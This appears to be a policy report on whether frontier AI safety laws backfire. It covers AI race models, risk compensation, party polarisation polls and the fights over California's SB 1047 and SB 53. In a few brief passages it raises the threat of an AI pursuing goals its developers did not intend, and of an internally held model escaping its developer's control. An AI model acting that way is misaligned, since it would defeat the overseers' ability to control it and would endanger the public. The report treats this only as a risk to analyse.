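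People in a laboratory version of the race did not respond to risk as the theory suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Unsafe moves raised a participant's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

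Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe move, and nor did their general attitude to risk. The best predictor was whether their opponent had just made an unsafe move. People who were behind also seemed to take more chances, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the participants were not running AI companies. If companies behave similarly, assuring them that their rivals are also being careful may achieve more than harsher penalties, and a rule that binds only some companies could make the others either more or less careful.

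### When slowing down adds danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models a race in which a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them, but each gains by arriving first. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming research to AI that outperforms every human scientist, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each may use for research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%.

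These figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts the strength of the competition until the companies race at the assumed speed. The model is more useful for explaining when a speed limit helps. It assumes that a dangerous AI model adds risk every month it exists, and that each step up to a stronger one adds further risk. Safety research reduces both risks. In the main version, a year of it cuts the later danger by almost two-thirds.

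A slower race gives researchers more time before each step, but it also leaves the world with each dangerous model for longer. Slowing down would increase the total risk if all the danger came from this longer exposure, at a constant rate, or if researchers learned nothing from the extra time. This is a more precise version of the disagreement over Belrose's argument against a pause. She doubted that researchers could learn much without stronger models to study. The model of the race also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists. If the danger continued, reaching that point quickly would be worth less.

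In the model, rules that don't limit speed reduce risk less. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan finds that such an agreement does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the assumed level, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. That would be a large improvement, not a backfire, but catastrophe would still be more likely than not.

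### Carelessness, false assurance and unreleased models

Protection can make people careless. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the safety features required in new American cars had not reduced total road deaths, because drivers responded by taking more risks. He concluded that pedestrian deaths had offset the lives saved inside cars. Later research has been less pessimistic. A 2003 study of American seat belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. It found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully.

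Even if Peltzman was right, drivers' added carelessness only roughly cancelled the benefit of car safety rules. For an AI law to backfire this way, people would have to react more strongly than he reported for drivers. For example, a company whose model has passed a required test might let it run with less supervision, or a user might stop checking its work. Finding out would require comparing how much freedom people give to similar models with and without the required test. The evidence from cars cannot settle this, because drivers suffer much of the harm from their own carelessness and AI companies may not.

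Weak rules may also give false assurance. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that companies respond to risk-based rules by reducing their formal exposure instead of the harm. They may move a function to another company or country, pass the risk to their customers, or replace a regulated practice with a similar one that attracts less notice. The rule then appears to succeed while the harm occurs elsewhere. The argument is based on incentives, and the paper does not measure how often companies do this.

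*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) supports part of the worry with a model in which users learn from the media which developers are careful, and developers who behave badly lose their reputation. This can make safe development spread, but it fails if the information is too unreliable or too expensive to obtain. Safety plans that companies write for show could fail for the same reason. However, the model does not show that bad information is worse than none, which would have to be true for the rules to backfire.

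A weak law that gives false assurance backfires only if a stronger law, or greater caution, would otherwise have followed. So far American legislators do not seem to have relaxed, since members of Congress continued to draft bills on frontier AI after California and New York had passed theirs. It is harder to know whether the existing laws have reassured the public, or whether some legislators would have supported stronger bills if the states had done nothing.

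Leicht's warning that companies may keep their best models in-house applies to rules that govern a model's release but not its training. Keeping a model in-house would protect the public from its misuse. But outsiders would have less chance to find its faults, and it could still escape its developer's control from inside the company.

Gan's equations suggest that limiting release could also speed up research on stronger models. A company divides its computing power between customers, this research and safety, so if it serves fewer customers, it has more left for research. At the start of Gan's model, research gets 50% and customers get 45%. If a limit on release led a company to raise the research share to 75%, the 18-month period would shrink to about 16 months. But the formula leaves out the revenue the company would lose, which it needs to buy chips, so the limit could instead slow research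 down.

Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to hide models by regulating internal use too, as SB 53 does. Under that law, a large developer's safety plan must cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, and the developer must send summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. A company could have good reasons for not releasing a model, including safety, so the number of unreleased models is poor evidence that a rule has backfired. Better evidence would be a company that withheld a model because of a release rule and then used it internally with fewer precautions than it would have taken for a public release.

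### Few companies or many

Rules can also reduce the number of companies building advanced AI, because big companies can more easily afford licences and expensive tests. Some people would welcome a smaller field. Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, described the trade-off in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin in September 2025. Two leading companies can coordinate more easily than ten, and a regulator has fewer of them to watch. But if everything goes well, a very small number of people will control an extremely powerful technology, and Toner thinks such arrangements have usually ended badly for everybody else.

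Toner complained that the two sides rarely engage with each other. One side believes that AI may kill everyone and so accepts concentration of power, while the other dismisses that danger and wants to spread power as widely as possible. When Wiblin asked what to do if both risks were moderate, Toner said that both might be high. She thinks neither extreme is a solution. Her best hope is that AI will develop gradually enough for other companies to catch up without any of them being able to cause a disaster. She also wants more work on giving employees of AI companies a say in what they build. Taxes and competition law could spread the wealth and power, but she does not think they would make the technology safe.

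The computer scientist Andy Konwinski puts more weight on the danger of concentrated power. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he thinks that restricting access in the name of safety is letting a handful of private companies decide who may work on the most advanced systems. He proposes a shared research effort with enough resources to compete with those companies, though he does not ask for openness regardless of the risks.

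The race models support the first half of Toner's trade-off. In Han's short race, adding teams makes it more likely that somebody will cut corners. In Gan's model, adding companies makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given speed stays the same. If each new company brings its own danger, the companies may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Neither model includes the danger that a successful company or government will abuse its power, so we can't use them to judge whether a smaller field would be better overall.

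The choice may still be less stark than it looks. Gan's common speed limit removes most of the risk even with three companies in the race, so a regulator that could enforce one would have less need to reduce the number of companies. Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its discoveries immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research brings the shared danger closer for itself as well as its rivals. They all therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen together, without a regulator or a concentration of power.

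Real companies publish late and keep some discoveries secret, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign rivals. The catastrophe Gan considers is an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Publishing everything would not stop someone from using the same discoveries to build a weapon, the danger that makes many people want fewer developers.

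## Whether safety laws and campaigns make AI a partisan issue

Critics of campaigning fear that safety bills will divide the parties over AI. American voters now differ by party in their views of AI companies and of the government's ability to regulate them, but they differ less over whether AI needs rules. The change of president in 2025 explains more of the division than any safety bill does.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

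Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied AI laws that American states passed between 2019 and 2022, when the subject was new and the parties often agreed on it. They describe four triggers that can set the parties against each other:

- **The definition of the problem.** Legislators of both parties worry about software that nobody can inspect. If the problem is racial bias, they tend to fall back on their parties' existing views about race.
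- **The policy tool.** Both parties accept rules that make a company tell people it is using AI. Republicans are more likely to object when a rule gives the government more staff or power.
- **The people who take part.** Academics can reassure both sides, while a contest between business associations and civil rights groups looks familiar and splits legislators in the familiar way.
- **The policy subsystem.** This is the circle of committees, agencies, lobbyists and experts that deals with a subject such as insurance or policing. An AI bill that lands in a subsystem inherits its quarrels.

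Because AI touches so many subjects, a bill's sponsors have some choice about which policy area it falls under. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for presenting an issue so as to place it in the area where it has the best chance of success.

Idaho's 2019 law covers software that estimates whether it is safe to release a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents called this a theoretical problem. The Republican sponsor then agreed to drop a requirement that the tools be free of bias, but kept one that opened them to public inspection. He also talked about technology and constitutional rights in general instead of criminal justice. The legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bill had help from a trade group for bail insurers, who would lose business if software persuaded judges to release more people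 without bail.

In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers get applicants' consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. The amendment had no means of enforcement, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for large exemptions, and no academics testified. In 2022, a Colorado bill to pause purchases of facial recognition systems by police and schools won support from some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, a young company with little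 lobbying experience.

These cases make the theory plausible, but the two Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses and the people they regulated, so it is hard to say which trigger mattered. Jacobson and colleagues also chose only bills that became law, which leaves out any that failed because of a partisan fight. None of the four laws dealt with catastrophic risk, and all of them came before ChatGPT made AI a national issue.

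The researchers also surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 from 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. Nobody from California or Texas answered, and those who replied are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a party gap of less than about 18 points could easily be due to chance.

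The parties differed more on how to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans; most Republicans preferred something looser. Similar shares of both parties, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports a similar pattern among local officials in 2022 and 2023. Republican officials were less favourable to regulation than Democratic officials in both years, but support rose in 2023, when a majority of Republican officials backed it.

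Jacobson and colleagues think the early agreement narrowed because AI became linked to subjects the parties already disagreed on, companies learned to coordinate their lobbying, and legislators moved from notices and consent forms to stronger rules. Some of the agreement had also been shallow. A Republican might vote for a consent rule because it implied that AI was acceptable in hiring, while a Democrat might see the same rule as a first step towards something stricter. A tougher bill would then expose an existing disagreement rather than create one.

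By these criteria, the frontier safety laws in California and New York should divide the parties less than most AI laws. They concern a danger that neither party has adopted as its issue, and they mainly require companies to disclose information. They are most likely to set off the third trigger, because AI developers are now much better organised than Clearview was in 2022. Colorado's later act against algorithmic discrimination raises the same kind of argument as the insurance bill. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium, which includes conditions about unions and climate change, sets off nearly every trigger.

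### When people dislike the remedy

A safety bill might also change what people believe about the danger. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that people who dislike the usual remedy for a problem become more sceptical that the problem exists. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed response. Only 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the response was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, such as through new green technology. The remedy made no difference to Democrats, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014).

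Liberals did something similar with crime. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down the number of violent home break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

If people respond to AI the same way, a campaign for strict regulation could persuade some conservatives that AI is harmless. But the experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, so the 33-point difference probably comes from a few dozen Republicans in each group. Larger studies of climate messages have found much smaller effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), whose many co-authors include Campbell and Kay, tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little by party. The study measured attitudes to the environment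 in general, so it does not refute the 2014 result, but it is a good reason to expect a smaller effect outside the laboratory.

Solution aversion is also less likely with AI because it requires people to dislike the solution, and most Republican voters say they want more regulation of AI. The effect is more likely with remedies that Republicans do dislike. In a May 2026 poll (Fox News, 2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. A campaign that presents a treaty as the only answer might therefore reduce Republicans' belief in the danger more than a campaign for safety testing would.

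### What the polls measure

Several pollsters have asked about AI often enough to show changes in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) tracks general concern back to 2021, and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares trust in 2024 and 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys by a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and 1,241 people answered both. The reputation scores come from an annual Harris poll for Axios.

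The newest figures are from a national AP-NORC poll, summarised in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), and from the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia. Gallup asked about safety rules in 2025. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked about a review of AI models in a June 2026 poll reported by the Star-Telegram.

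In the table, an arrow separates successive surveys. The last column gives the party with the higher figure and its lead in points.

| Source and date | Answer or measure | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2023 → June 2025 → June 2026 | "More concerned than excited" about AI's increased use in daily life | 46% → 51% → 56% | 59% → 50% → 49% | R 13 → D 1 → D 7 |
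| Labow, 24–28 September 2026 | AI in the US is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | D 22 |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | D 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March → June–July 2026 | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% | D 24 → D 22 |
| Star-Telegram, 10–11 June 2026 | Support a "formal review process" for AI models | 76% | 64% | D 12 |
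| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 7–15 October 2026, Georgia only | US government should do more to regulate AI, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves | 82% | 61% | D 21 |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 → February 2026 | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% → 74% | 70% → 61% | R 16 → D 13 |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 → February 2026 | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% → 65% | 60% → 53% | R 1 → D 12 |
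| Axios, 2024 → 2026 | OpenAI's reputation score | – | – | R 1 → R 12 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March → June–July 2026 | Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% → 69% | 39% → 54% | D 18 → D 15 |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 7–15 October 2026, Georgia only | Oppose more data centres for AI | 79% | 47% | D 32 |

Democrats are now more concerned about AI in general than Republicans are, a reversal from 2021, when Republicans were the more concerned party by 14 points. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found the parties almost level in June 2025, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. They had converged because Republicans were becoming less worried and Democrats more worried. A year later Democrats were more concerned by 7 points, half the 2021 gap.

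Most of the change in concern about AI came from the ends of the political spectrum. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, according to Pew Research Center. It hardly changed among moderates in both parties. Committed partisans tend to follow politics closely, so we would expect this pattern if people took their views on AI from politicians they already liked.

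Support for AI rules is more stable. The gap between the parties in Annenberg's surveys was 24 points in early 2026 and 22 points in the summer, and the small rise in support within each party could be chance. The gap did not visibly widen even though the industry's super PAC had by then been attacking sponsors of safety bills for months. The four months between the surveys are too short to rule out slow polarisation.

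The gap between the parties depends a lot on the question. It was 9 points when Gallup asked about keeping safety rules and more than 20 when Annenberg and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked whether the government should do more. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, another 2026 poll, found a gap of 4 points, with 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanting more regulation to limit AI's harm to society. A Democrat who says the government has done too little may be partly criticising Trump, so Annenberg's question probably exaggerates the disagreement about rules. The variation also fits the state legislators' answers, since the parties differ more over the government's role than over the danger.

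Republicans and Democrats agree on the aim closest to frontier safety, which is keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that this should be a high priority for the government, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. Hardly anyone would argue for losing control of AI, though, so this does not guarantee agreement on a law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment. A politician can therefore make a safety rule partisan by describing it as helping China or protecting the climate, even if both parties share its aim.

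Republicans and Democrats have each had less confidence in the government to regulate AI when the other party held the presidency. In 2024, under Biden, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to have little or no confidence in the government to do this. By February 2026, under Trump, Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans. In a March 2025 survey described by Anderson and Bishop, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% trusted the United States.

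Republicans and Democrats also distrusted the companies about equally in 2024, but two years later Democrats were clearly more suspicious. According to Axios, the party gap has widened for OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and X, but is only 1 point for Anthropic. If the fight over safety laws were driving these opinions, one would expect a large gap for Anthropic, which has called for such laws. Anthropic has also quarrelled with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models, which may have made some Republicans like it less. The other companies' gaps look more like a response to Trump's friendliness towards the industry.

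Voters do not yet consistently trust one party more on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties were almost level, and 39% of adults said they could trust neither.

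But people divide by party when a pollster names a politician. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the survey's eight topics, but far larger than the gap over whether the government had done too little.

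### What else could have divided the parties

The change of president explains more of the shift in party views than anything else. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the party gap on concern shifted most, by 10 points, between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law later in 2025. SB 1047 came earlier, but most voters outside California had little reason to notice it. A new president also explains why Republicans gained confidence in the government while Democrats lost it. A safety bill might have made Republicans suspicious of regulators, but it is hard to see how it would have made them more trusting.

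Safety policy could still have influenced Trump. The most plausible case of a safety policy helping to divide the parties is Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. But he revoked dozens of Biden's orders that day, and he is hostile to regulation well beyond AI. Rothschild notes that in September 2026 Trump attacked people who warn of an AI catastrophe. If Republican voters become less worried about AI over the next year, those warnings will have played some part, although Trump chose how to respond to them.

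Fear for jobs explains part of the change among Democrats. Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share went from 70% to 68%. Axios suggests that some of the shift among Democrats comes from younger people, who lean Democratic and worry about entry-level work.

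*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* describes a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who AI will help and hurt. Their beliefs already followed party lines, and people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. A frontier safety bill isn't needed to explain any of this. Partisanship may also be shaping beliefs about AI, if Democrats who dislike Trump's closeness to AI companies have become more willing to believe that AI will take their jobs.

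Data centres have made AI less popular without widening the national gap between the parties. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to building them nearby rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. That could change, as Republicans in Georgia are much less hostile to data centres than Democrats there, though the Georgia poll asked about construction in general and not in the respondent's own area. The environmental side of the issue is more divisive still. In the summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the environment, a gap of 21 points, compared with 9 points on children's safety online. A safety campaign that joins the dispute over data centres would therefore move towards one of the more partisan AI issues.

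China may become a stronger source of division. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down if the US might then fall behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead. People who accept the danger can therefore still disagree about a pause.

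Climate change is the precedent that safety advocates fear most, and it suggests that the present agreement on AI could disappear within a decade. In the late 1990s, Republican and Democratic voters gave similar answers about whether global warming had begun. By 2008 they were more than 30 points apart. The United States had still not passed a national cap on carbon emissions, and the Republican presidential candidate that year, John McCain, was campaigning for one. So an issue can divide voters before a strong law passes, even when a party's own nominee supports such a law. But opponents already had the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions, to campaign against. Climate policy also threatened to raise most voters' fuel bills, whereas frontier safety laws impose duties on only a handful of companies. That makes a popular backlash against such laws less likely, but it doesn't make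 the companies less likely to campaign against them.

### How to isolate the effect of a safety bill

No poll so far can say how much a safety bill changed people's views, because voters were hearing about Trump, data centres and jobs at the same time. A study would have to estimate how the parties would have moved without the bill. One way is to survey the same people before and after a prominent bill, in the state that debates it and in similar states with no such bill. Let G be the share of Democrats who want safety rules minus the share of Republicans who do. The bill's effect on the gap is then

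(change in G in the state with the bill) − (change in G in the other states)

In an invented example, the partisan gap grows from 20 to 27 points in the state with the bill and from 20 to 25 elsewhere. The bill would account for 2 points of the 7-point increase, and the other 5 would have happened anyway. This estimate is correct only if the gap would have changed equally in both places without the bill. It also misses any effect that spreads through national news. If a California bill also divided voters in Ohio, the gap would grow in both states, and subtracting Ohio's change would remove part of the bill's effect.

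By a rough calculation, a study would have to interview more than 10,000 people twice to reliably detect a 5-point effect. That is about ten times as many people as answered both Annenberg surveys. If such effects exist, the need for such a large sample may be why nobody has noticed them.

An experiment could separate the possible causes more cheaply. Researchers would give several thousand people the same description of a danger from AI, then randomly assign them to read about no bill, a law requiring published safety plans, or a strict licensing system. They would also randomly vary whether the sponsors were Democrats, Republicans or both, and whether the text mentioned Trump's opposition. If Republicans became less worried after reading about a licensing system, regardless of its sponsor, that would point to solution aversion. If they reacted only to a Democratic sponsor or to Trump's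 view, they would be following their party. Interviewing participants again a month later would show whether the effect lasted, though reading one text can't reproduce the effect of years of campaigning.

The researchers should publish each party's level of support for safety rules as well as the gap between the parties. If a bill raised support by 10 points among Democrats and 2 points among Republicans, the issue would become more partisan, but more people in both parties would favour safety rules. A fall in Republican support would be worrying, especially among legislators, because a lasting federal law would probably need their votes. Surveys like the one that reached 129 state legislators are too small to detect such a fall, so researchers would have to compare the same legislators' voting records and public statements before and after a safety bill became prominent.

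## Whether safety bills provoke a stronger opposition

Most voters probably never noticed the safety bills, but the companies that would have to obey them did. Some critics think the bills created the opposition that now threatens them. Even if these critics are right, the bills have backfired only if that opposition has reduced safety more than the bills increased it.

### When a policy provokes its opponents

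The political scientist Eric Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, argues that policies provoke a backlash when they impose losses or go too far. A loss is not enough by itself, though. As SoRelle (2025), in a review of *Countermobilization*, explains, his theory requires three conditions at once:

- **Motive.** People believe that the policy takes something substantial from them.
- **Means.** They have the money and organisation to keep up a fight.
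- **Opportunity.** They can find officials willing to help. The United States offers many chances, because opponents who lose in one legislature, agency or court can try another.

Patashnik also studied policies that provoked no such reaction, including the bailout of savings and loan associations and the extension of welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions. He concluded from New York Times articles published between 1960 and 2019 that backlashes have become more common since the 1970s, partly because the parties have moved apart. Newspapers seldom report on laws that nobody fights, so these articles cannot show what share of policies provoke a backlash.

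A frontier safety bill meets all three conditions almost by design. It puts its costs on a few very rich companies, which can fight it in a state capital, in Congress, at the White House and in elections. Everybody benefits from the disasters it prevents, but because those disasters never happen, few people will organise to defend it. Patashnik's theory therefore predicts a fight over any rule that costs developers a lot, and suggests that sponsors can reduce the opposition by asking for less.

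SoRelle doubts that "backlash" is the right word when interest groups organise to avoid losing money, since they do this all the time. She would reserve the word for people who fear losing status. For a safety bill, the label matters less than whether the companies would have organised anyway.

A backlash can also remove one part of a policy and leave the rest. In the 1970s the federal government required new cars to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the driver buckled up. Drivers hated it and Congress soon ended the requirement, but new cars still had to have seat belts.

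### SB 1047 and its opponents

California's SB 1047 asked for a lot. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the final version would have required the developer of a very large model to:

- write a safety plan before training began, and let the state's Attorney General see all of it;
- be able to shut the model down completely;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
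- report safety incidents to the Attorney General.

It would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The Attorney General could have sued companies that broke the rules. Businesses that rent out computing power would have had to check whether a customer planned to train a model covered by the bill. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the definition of a covered model.

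Earlier versions of the bill were stricter in some ways. They would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury and allowed a new state agency to charge them fees. The sponsors removed both provisions, but the number of legislators voting against the bill still grew. In the spring, three Senate committees approved it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1. In the Assembly, the first committee to consider it recorded no votes against, the second recorded 1 and the third recorded 3. The full Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. The Senate totals come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which cites pages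 of the legislature's journals. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives slightly different figures for the two August votes, 49 to 15 and 29 to 9.

Most of the new opposition in the Senate came from higher turnout, since 39 senators voted in August and 33 in May, while support fell by only two votes. This weakens the case that the bill was mobilising opponents faster than the amendments were calming them. The Assembly vote also didn't split strictly along party lines, since nine Republicans and seven Democrats opposed the bill and two Republicans voted for it.

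The industry was divided too. Astral Codex Ten, which drew on anonymous supporters of the bill, lists OpenAI, Meta and Google among the opponents, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic did so after some changes. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned loudly against it, and the investor Ron Conway, a major donor to Newsom, did so more quietly. Californians backed the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll question whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

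Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, blame part of the uproar on the early drafts, which included perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that might have had large effects on open models. If they are right, some of the opposition was avoidable. Companies and investors had organised against the February version, and the August amendments did not end their opposition.

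Newsom justified the veto partly with a backfire argument. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten argues that this was insincere, since no organised group was demanding stricter rules for small models. But Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he promised to work with the legislature on another law. He announced a group of AI advisers the day he issued the veto.

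The claim that safety bills create the opposition that defeats them is at least partly true of SB 1047, which attracted powerful opponents and failed. But its defeat alone does not mean it backfired, because California had no such law before Wiener introduced the bill and still had none after the veto.

### Narrower laws, and opposition to them too

After the veto, some supporters of SB 1047 warned the industry that it had turned down the mildest bill it would ever see. They suggested that next time safety advocates would ally with unions and other critics of technology to demand much more. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had opposed the bill, urged them not to. He proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and thought serious work on any one of them could produce something sensible.

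Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was close to what Ball had suggested. Wiener drew on the work of Newsom's advisers, and Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

| Subject | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one and let the Attorney General see all of it | Publish one and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
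| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report to the Attorney General | Report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | Protection from retaliation |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December on the condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The two laws now differ mainly in details, such as how long a developer has to report a serious incident (72 hours in New York, usually 15 days in California). Both place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

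The fight over SB 1047 may have led sponsors in several states to ask for less in these laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), consider it part of the reason. But SB 1047 also led Newsom to promise a law and appoint the advisers whose work helped Wiener write one. Without SB 1047, California might have passed a stronger law later or no law at all. No law seems more likely, because no other state had a frontier safety law to copy.

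SB 53 required less, but it still met opposition. As the bill approached a vote in September 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that AI companies opposed it as the first step towards heavier rules. OpenAI compared it to the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that seemed simple but has since delayed housing projects through years of litigation. Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would make companies do what the leading ones already did.

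If companies fight a bill because of the laws that might follow it, making the bill milder gives them little reason to stop, so careful drafting may not prevent a backlash. The narrower SB 53 did not win over the industry, but Newsom signed it over OpenAI's objections.

### The campaign for preemption

The campaign to block state AI laws is the most serious harm that critics attribute to the safety bills. The ten-year freeze in the House's 2025 budget bill would have covered state AI laws in employment, health care and financial services, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A company concerned only about frontier safety bills would not have needed such a broad freeze. When the House passed the budget bill that May, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was law. The Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1.

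The best evidence for a link to the safety bills is a sentence by Albergotti, who had heard that the White House saw SB 53 as "another reason" to block state rules. He did not name his source, and "another" implies that the White House already had reasons. SB 53 may have made officials keener on a policy they had adopted before it passed.

Late in 2025 supporters of preemption tried again in Congress and failed. Steve Bannon told Axios that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had "face-planted twice" (*Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025). Trump then issued his executive order in December. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) describes it as the result of months of lobbying by companies including OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. Executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained about the growing number of state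 laws. Sacks told reporters that the government would target the most burdensome laws, and called Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination "probably the most excessive". He was unsure whether the government would challenge California or New York, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

The frontier safety bills may have mattered more than their small number suggests, because OpenAI and Google had more to fear from a law aimed at them than from one about AI in job interviews. But the companies would almost certainly have sought preemption even without the safety bills.

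The order has had less effect than its opponents feared. Only Congress can override state laws outright, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025). In the Office of the Governor of California's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, accused Trump of "running a con" and defended California's right to regulate AI. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and by September 2026 Illinois had a frontier safety law too. The attempt to stop state laws had itself mobilised opponents, including Republicans such as Bannon.

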